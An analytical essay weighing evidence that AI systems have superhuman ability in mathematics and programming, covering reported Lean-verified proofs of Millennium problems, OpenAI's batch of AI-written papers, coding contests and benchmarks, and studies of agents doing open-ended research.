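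It is less clear how far the system outdid people. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer recalled that everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were already working on it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that they accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which the company denied. If they are right, OpenAI's proof is partly a human achievement. Otherwise, its system overtook specialists who were close to a solution, which shows great speed but not that they couldn't have solved the problem themselves.

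Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their own paper on 20 November, claiming that infinite speed is possible even without an outside force. Two days later, nobody outside the team had checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

The Yang–Mills claim concerns the equations behind three of the four forces of nature. Physicists already trust these equations, but mathematicians wanted proof that the theory makes sense without approximations. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess its proof, and they checked that the statement in the Lean code was the right one. They had also seen the 1,147-page written version, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" it. The proof settles only half of the Millennium problem, leaving open whether the theory rules out massless particles.

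Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that the proof extends methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. On that view, the model supplied an enormous amount of expert labour on an existing approach, which is very valuable but different from finding ideas that people couldn't.

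### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is older and more famous. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

This sum works only for some values of s, but mathematicians extend the function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from the negative even numbers, every s with ζ(s) = 0 has a real part of exactly one half. If he was right, the formula that predicts how many primes there are below a given number has the smallest possible error. In 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian used computers to confirm this real part for trillions of these values, but there are infinitely many, so confirming it for all of them requires a proof.

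Alpöge released a proof that he had found with an internal version of Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof satisfies all four of Buzzard's criteria. The statement was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, so Alpöge didn't write it himself. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement, and several independent kernels accepted the proof. Two of those kernels have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

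Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology separately confirmed that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The checks also cover a more general hypothesis about a family of related functions. For an argument of that length, they are much better evidence than a few referees could have provided.

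The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but pointed out that the rules predate AI. The delay is mostly procedural and is little evidence of whether the proof is right.

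Alpöge and Claude produced the proof together. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some in areas where he admits he isn't yet an expert. Mathematicians had tried and failed for 167 years, but nobody knows whether Claude would have found the approach without him. A separate study that appeared on the same day claims a human proof, so if it holds up, people will have reached the result too.

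### Hundreds of less famous problems

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. The company posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group answers one of those problems, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of them. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a service OpenAI already sells.

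Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated the central argument of one and a construction the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen others. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the results without a Lean proof, which make up more than half. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

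The formally checked results alone would be a remarkable output. If each group has about one main result, the 42% that were formally checked come to roughly 150 solved problems. Their importance is harder to establish. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and thought seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one of the seven had a Lean proof. Some mathematicians suspect that the model itself came up with many of the questions, because they are so specific. If no person had asked those questions, the answers don't clearly meet the condition of independent value.

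Choosing the successes afterwards also makes the model look more reliable than it is. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems it failed to solve. The physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel avoided this by publicly choosing a problem before anyone had solved it. He challenged AI companies to carry out a particle physics calculation so long that he expected it to be out of reach. A month later Claude had done it, as von Hippel (2026) recounts in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, a guest post on Anthropic's website.

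### Better than the best mathematicians?

Solving a problem that everyone else has failed to solve doesn't by itself make the solver superhuman. Andrew Wiles published the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, more than 350 years after Pierre de Fermat stated it. A model that solves one such problem could likewise be among the best mathematicians without surpassing them.

The range and speed of the recent results are stronger evidence. Even the best mathematicians usually work on a few subjects and may spend years on a major problem. AI systems have produced checked proofs about fluids, prime numbers and quantum theory within three months, along with many smaller results in other fields, and no individual has a comparable record. The systems had far more computing power than any mathematician uses, and in at least one case a human expert directed the work, but users can also have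 those advantages in practice.

Turning known proofs into Lean code allows a more direct comparison. Buzzard has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem and has led a community effort since 2024. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents finished the task in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of code. Buzzard compiled the code himself, but he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result because the proof was already known. Claude was vastly faster at work that people were paid to do, but the work required no new theorem.

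Proving precisely stated theorems can therefore reasonably be called a clearly demonstrated superhuman ability, at least for AI systems with very large computing budgets. It is also independently valued, since people have tried to prove theorems for more than two thousand years. It seems broad across mathematics, but nobody has listed fields in advance and compared a model with leading specialists in each.

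Many mathematicians think proving theorems is only part of their work. James Maynard of the University of Oxford was delighted by the Riemann proof but found it slightly unsatisfying that it came from AI. He noted that no person fully understands it yet. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, said that mathematicians can't yet learn much from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, although they could after it is seriously rewritten. Terence Tao argued in a lecture, described in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, that solving problems is a means to broader ends and that pursuing it blindly now harms mathematics.

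Others are much more enthusiastic. Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks the 722 manuscripts began a new era for mathematics, and Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science says that OpenAI's model has already solved entire research programmes. The disagreement is mostly about the purpose of mathematics. An engineer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can use a proof that nobody understands, but a mathematician looking for methods to apply to other problems gets much less from such a proof.

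### Programs that beat expert solutions

Programming is almost as easy to check as mathematics, because a program either passes hidden tests or fails them. At the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where teams of three students share one computer for five hours, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. That is a small lead in a single contest, and many of the world's best programmers are no longer students. In July 2025, the programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat an OpenAI system in the finals of a professional-level optimisation contest run by the website AtCoder, but models have improved too much since then for his win to be strong evidence about current ones.

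In a more recent test, AI systems each had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs using development data. Hidden test cases determined the score, so fitting only the development data would not have raised it. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than an expert's solution on 86 of 100 tasks, and by more than five points on 72 of them. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol beat the expert's solution on 81.

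With 100 tasks, the standard error of Claude's result is about 3.5 percentage points, so luck can't explain so many wins. The comparison with people is less certain. EconoTimes doesn't name the original study or report how long the experts worked. A scientist writing a program for a paper may stop improving it once it is good enough, while Claude used its whole allowance to raise the score. Each task also had only one expert solution. The result shows that Claude can usually improve on what an expert produced, but a fair contest would give leading experts the same 12 hours, starting program and target.

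Results were closer in *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can do the engineering work of building AI systems. On pre-training, the initial stage of building a model, Opus 5.5 scored 12.77 against the human baseline's 14.17, where lower is better, and used about half as much computing power. On the later training stage, it tied with the baseline. Each solved 18 tasks that the other did not.

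Testers can also check results in computer security, because they can see whether an attack has reached its target. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on attacks against a simulated network. A model that succeeds can carry out a long sequence of steps without help, but comparing it with the best human attackers would require giving them the same network and the same amount of time.

### Larger projects

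Models do less well when they have to keep building on their own code. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) contains 69 long tasks, such as writing a working interpreter for the programming language PHP and then extending it in later steps. The reference solution for the first step of that task is about 37,000 lines long. Opus 5.5 did best of the models tested, solving 18.5% of the tasks. It solved 34.7% of the tasks about making software faster and 8.8% of those about upgrading software to newer versions.

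The difference between these two kinds of task fits the idea that models do best when they have a single number to improve. On *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which measures how much agents can speed up whole programs, Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 each made at least 22 of 32 programs run at least twice as fast. No programmer could write a PHP interpreter in an afternoon, so the low scores on *Multi-step SWE* don't show that people are better under the same conditions. But programmers did build the original software over several years and kept it working while they changed it.

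A hidden test can also fail to measure what matters about a program. OpenAI and academic partners described eight projects where agents modernised research software. In one, the agents combined 15 quality checks for genetic data into a single program and cut the running time from over 15 hours to about 15 minutes. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* reports that across the projects, the agents couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct. The scientists spent less time writing code and more time checking it.

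### Research without an answer key

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested models on research with no answer key. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. They did all the engineering themselves and wrote up their findings. The researchers who had written the original papers judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

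Two papers is a very small sample, and the authors may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Newer models might also do better. However, the study separates two abilities that contests combine. The agents succeeded at carrying out an experiment, but the people who knew the questions best thought the agents had failed at deciding whether it answered an interesting question.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Opus 5.5, writing in its *System Card* (2026) that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". It also found no sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI. Anthropic has commercial reasons to advertise its model's ability, which makes this admission more credible, though it also has reasons to reassure regulators. The same model beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific tasks, so even a large lead on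 tasks with a fixed score evidently doesn't mean a model can do a scientist's job.

Software companies seem to have run into the same problem. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. One explanation is that writing code is only part of the work. If a fraction k of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, total output is multiplied by

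1 / (1 − k + k/s)

An increase of 180% means 2.8 times as much activity. If this corresponds to coding 2.8 times faster, and coding was 36% of the work, output would rise by 30%, which matches what the researchers found. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, output would be only 56% higher than it was originally. The rest of the time goes to tasks such as deciding what to build, testing it with users and agreeing on changes.

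The 36% is only an illustration, because extra activity isn't the same as extra speed, and some of the new code may have been of little use. The downloads also depend on how much software people want. But the formula shows why models could be far better than people at writing code while the public gets few additional useful programs.

The evidence from mathematics and programming therefore supports a claim of superhuman ability mainly where somebody has already stated the problem precisely and a computer can recognise a solution. Such problems include a great deal of valuable work, and will include more as people find ways to check other tasks automatically. The evidence doesn't yet support the claim for choosing the problem, recognising that a test measures the wrong thing, or explaining a result so that others can build on it. Models may be good at these too, but their results were much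 weaker in the tests where people had to judge them.
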